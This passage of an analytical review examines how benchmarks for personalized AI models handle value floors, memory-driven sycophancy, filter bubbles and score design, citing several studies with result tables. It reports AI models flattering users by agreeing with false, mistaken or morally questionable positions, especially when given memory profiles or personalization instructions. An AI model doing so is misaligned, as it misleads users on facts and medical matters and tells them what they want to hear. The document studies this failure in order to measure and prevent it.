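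Some of the views they want to exclude don't clearly violate any of the four standards. For example, they object to a model that leaves same-sex couples out of its answers in places where most people disapprove of such couples. But a model could leave these couples out of the stories it writes and still be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, especially in the 67 countries where same-sex activity is a crime. To rule this out, the floor must also include a commitment to equal treatment. There are good arguments for that commitment, but it is a moral value that can't be derived from external measurement.

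Even minor rules can reflect the taste of whoever writes them. Kazeev and Phan want models to follow local conventions such as date formats, but make an exception for imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense", presumably as a joke. An American who asks for an oven temperature needs it in Fahrenheit, so a benchmark that required Celsius would penalize the useful answer.

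They propose publishing the floor with its reasons and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This would open the preferences behind the floor to criticism, though it wouldn't remove them. Without a stated floor, the raters a company happens to hire set one implicitly, so omitting it isn't neutral either. Their ratings may be a poor basis for a floor, because some people score reworded versions of the same harmful request very differently.

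### Whether personalization increases false agreement

Personalization could make sycophancy worse by giving a model more information about what the user wants to hear. The most realistic test is by Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks and send an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

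| Model | Sycophantic answers without any history | Change with the student's conversations, in points | Change with a memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

A memory profile is a summary of what the model has learned about the user. Jain and colleagues supplied it along with an instruction to personalize, so the instruction may explain some of the increase. Knowledge of the user can't be the only cause, because unrelated synthetic conversations also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in three of the models.

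Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. Adding a one-paragraph description of the invented user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different user had little effect. Because the messages were tailored to each invented user, the descriptions were probably more relevant than a real assistant's memories would usually be.

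How a system stores its memories also matters. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and then asked models a related question. They counted how often an answer that had been right without any history changed to the user's error. The model saw either the full conversation or short notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

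| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the notes preserve the user's claim but lose the context that corrected it. In a further test of moral cases, the error rate with Mem0 was 42.1% when the user resisted the assistant's correction and 6.9% when the user accepted it. Notes also helped when the user had been right, fixing around 40% of the wrong answers on science and medicine. So memory seems to make models follow the user whether the user is right or wrong.

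The notes raised the error rate by only 1.5 to 2.6 points in science and medicine, where mistakes are clearest. The increase in moral cases was large but is harder to interpret, because an "error" there meant endorsing an action that conflicted with a widely accepted norm after the user had expressed a different one. Someone who favours personalization could say that a personal assistant should apply the user's own values.

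Kelley and Riedl (2026) found less cause for concern in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of invented users and saw no systematic rise in agreement with wrong factual answers. The descriptions made answers warmer and more hedged, but didn't change how much the models blamed the user in response to Reddit posts like those Jain and colleagues used.

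When people asked for personal advice, the descriptions made models more willing to question how the user saw the problem. An AI judge found the personalized answer more accepting of the user's view in only 27% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. But in debates, the descriptions made models more open to the user's position.

Kelley and Riedl's factual results conflict less with the others than they first appear to, because a random description usually has nothing to do with the claim in question. The mismatched descriptions in Meta's test were similar, and they had little effect. Personalization seems most likely to cause false agreement when the model has information about the user's views on the subject or instructions to personalize. Nobody has established how often that happens in ordinary use.

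In *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models had a median failure rate of 97% on 200 cases of sycophancy caused by memory. *PersistBench* used a search method that looked for cases where models fail, so the figure shows that nearly all the models have this weakness, but not how often it affects users. It also includes 100 cases in which the model should use its memories, which helps identify models that look safe only because they ignore them.

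### Filter bubbles

Personalization might also narrow what people see, even if every answer is true. A filter bubble forms when a system keeps selecting material that fits someone's existing views, so they seldom encounter others. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, warns that fitting a person's past judgments could amplify extreme preferences and reduce exposure to other perspectives. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility of echo chambers around individual users.

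Jain and colleagues tested part of this worry by having the students rate short explanations of US policies that models wrote with and without the student's chat history. The history made no significant difference on average. But when a model had guessed a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale than when it made no guess. This is decent evidence that models can mirror a user's politics. Jain and colleagues didn't measure whether the explanations affected anyone's beliefs.

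Requiring accuracy wouldn't prevent filter bubbles, because a model could give someone accurate explanations for a year and leave out the same objections every time. To detect this, a benchmark would have to assess many answers to the same person together instead of scoring each one separately.

### A poem, a political question and a medical fact

How much an answer should adapt to the user depends on the prompt, and a test can separate the parts of the answer that may vary between users from those that should not.

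| Prompt | What may vary with the user | What to score the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem for my sister's wedding. | Rhyme, length, humour, religious references | Whether it suits a wedding and gets the given details right |
| Should the city expand car-free streets? | Emphasis, and the recommendation if the user states a priority | Factual claims, and a fair account of each side |
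| Will antibiotics cure my flu? | Length, warmth, technical detail | The answer "no", and when to see a doctor |

When a user asks a model to write a poem, a benchmark can judge the result almost entirely by what that user likes. That no longer works when the user wrote the poem and asks whether it is good enough to send to a magazine. The model can phrase its criticism gently for one person and bluntly for another, but its verdict shouldn't depend on how much the person hopes for praise.

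Wu and Bodhwani use the question about car-free streets to distinguish three tests. The first checks whether an answer covers the main positions people hold, such as expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, or keeping current access. The second gives the model a priority, such as access for people with limited mobility, and checks whether the answer follows it. The third compares how often the model takes each position with the share of people who hold it.

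Matching the share of people who hold each view makes sense for a model that simulates a survey, but not for one that advises a single person. For advice, covering the main positions seems the better default, and it is appropriate to follow a priority the user has stated. A guess about the user's politics is a much weaker reason to change the recommendation. Researchers could test whether a model makes such changes by asking the same question once with a conservative user's history and once with a liberal user's. Both answers should contain the same facts and the best arguments on each side.

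The right answer to the medical question can change with a user's circumstances, but not with their beliefs about antibiotics. A test could use three profiles: one with nothing relevant in it, one recording that the user thinks antibiotics cured their last flu, and one recording a weakened immune system. The first two users should get the same medical content, while the third should also hear that they need to contact a doctor early. A model would fail if it deferred to the mistaken belief or ignored the profile altogether. *OP-Bench* (2026) classes agreeing with false facts separately from confirming false memories and endorsing exaggerated values, which helps show what kind of failure occurred.

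The way a benchmark combines the two kinds of score matters too. Suppose a user would rate a false but reassuring answer 0.9 and an accurate one 0.5. If accuracy counts for 20% of the total and the user's rating for 80%, the false answer wins by 0.72 to 0.60. Kazeev and Phan's idea of treating honesty and accuracy as limits suggests a different rule:

Score = the user's rating if the answer passes the shared checks, and 0 if it fails

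The accurate answer then wins 0.5 to 0, however pleasing the false one is. But giving a zero for any failure makes mistakes in the shared checks more serious. The AI judge in Meta's study disagreed with human verdicts on 7% to 8% of the items used to check it, even though it had reference information about the claims. A benchmark with this rule should therefore limit the shared checks to clear points, such as what antibiotics do, and have people review the doubtful cases.
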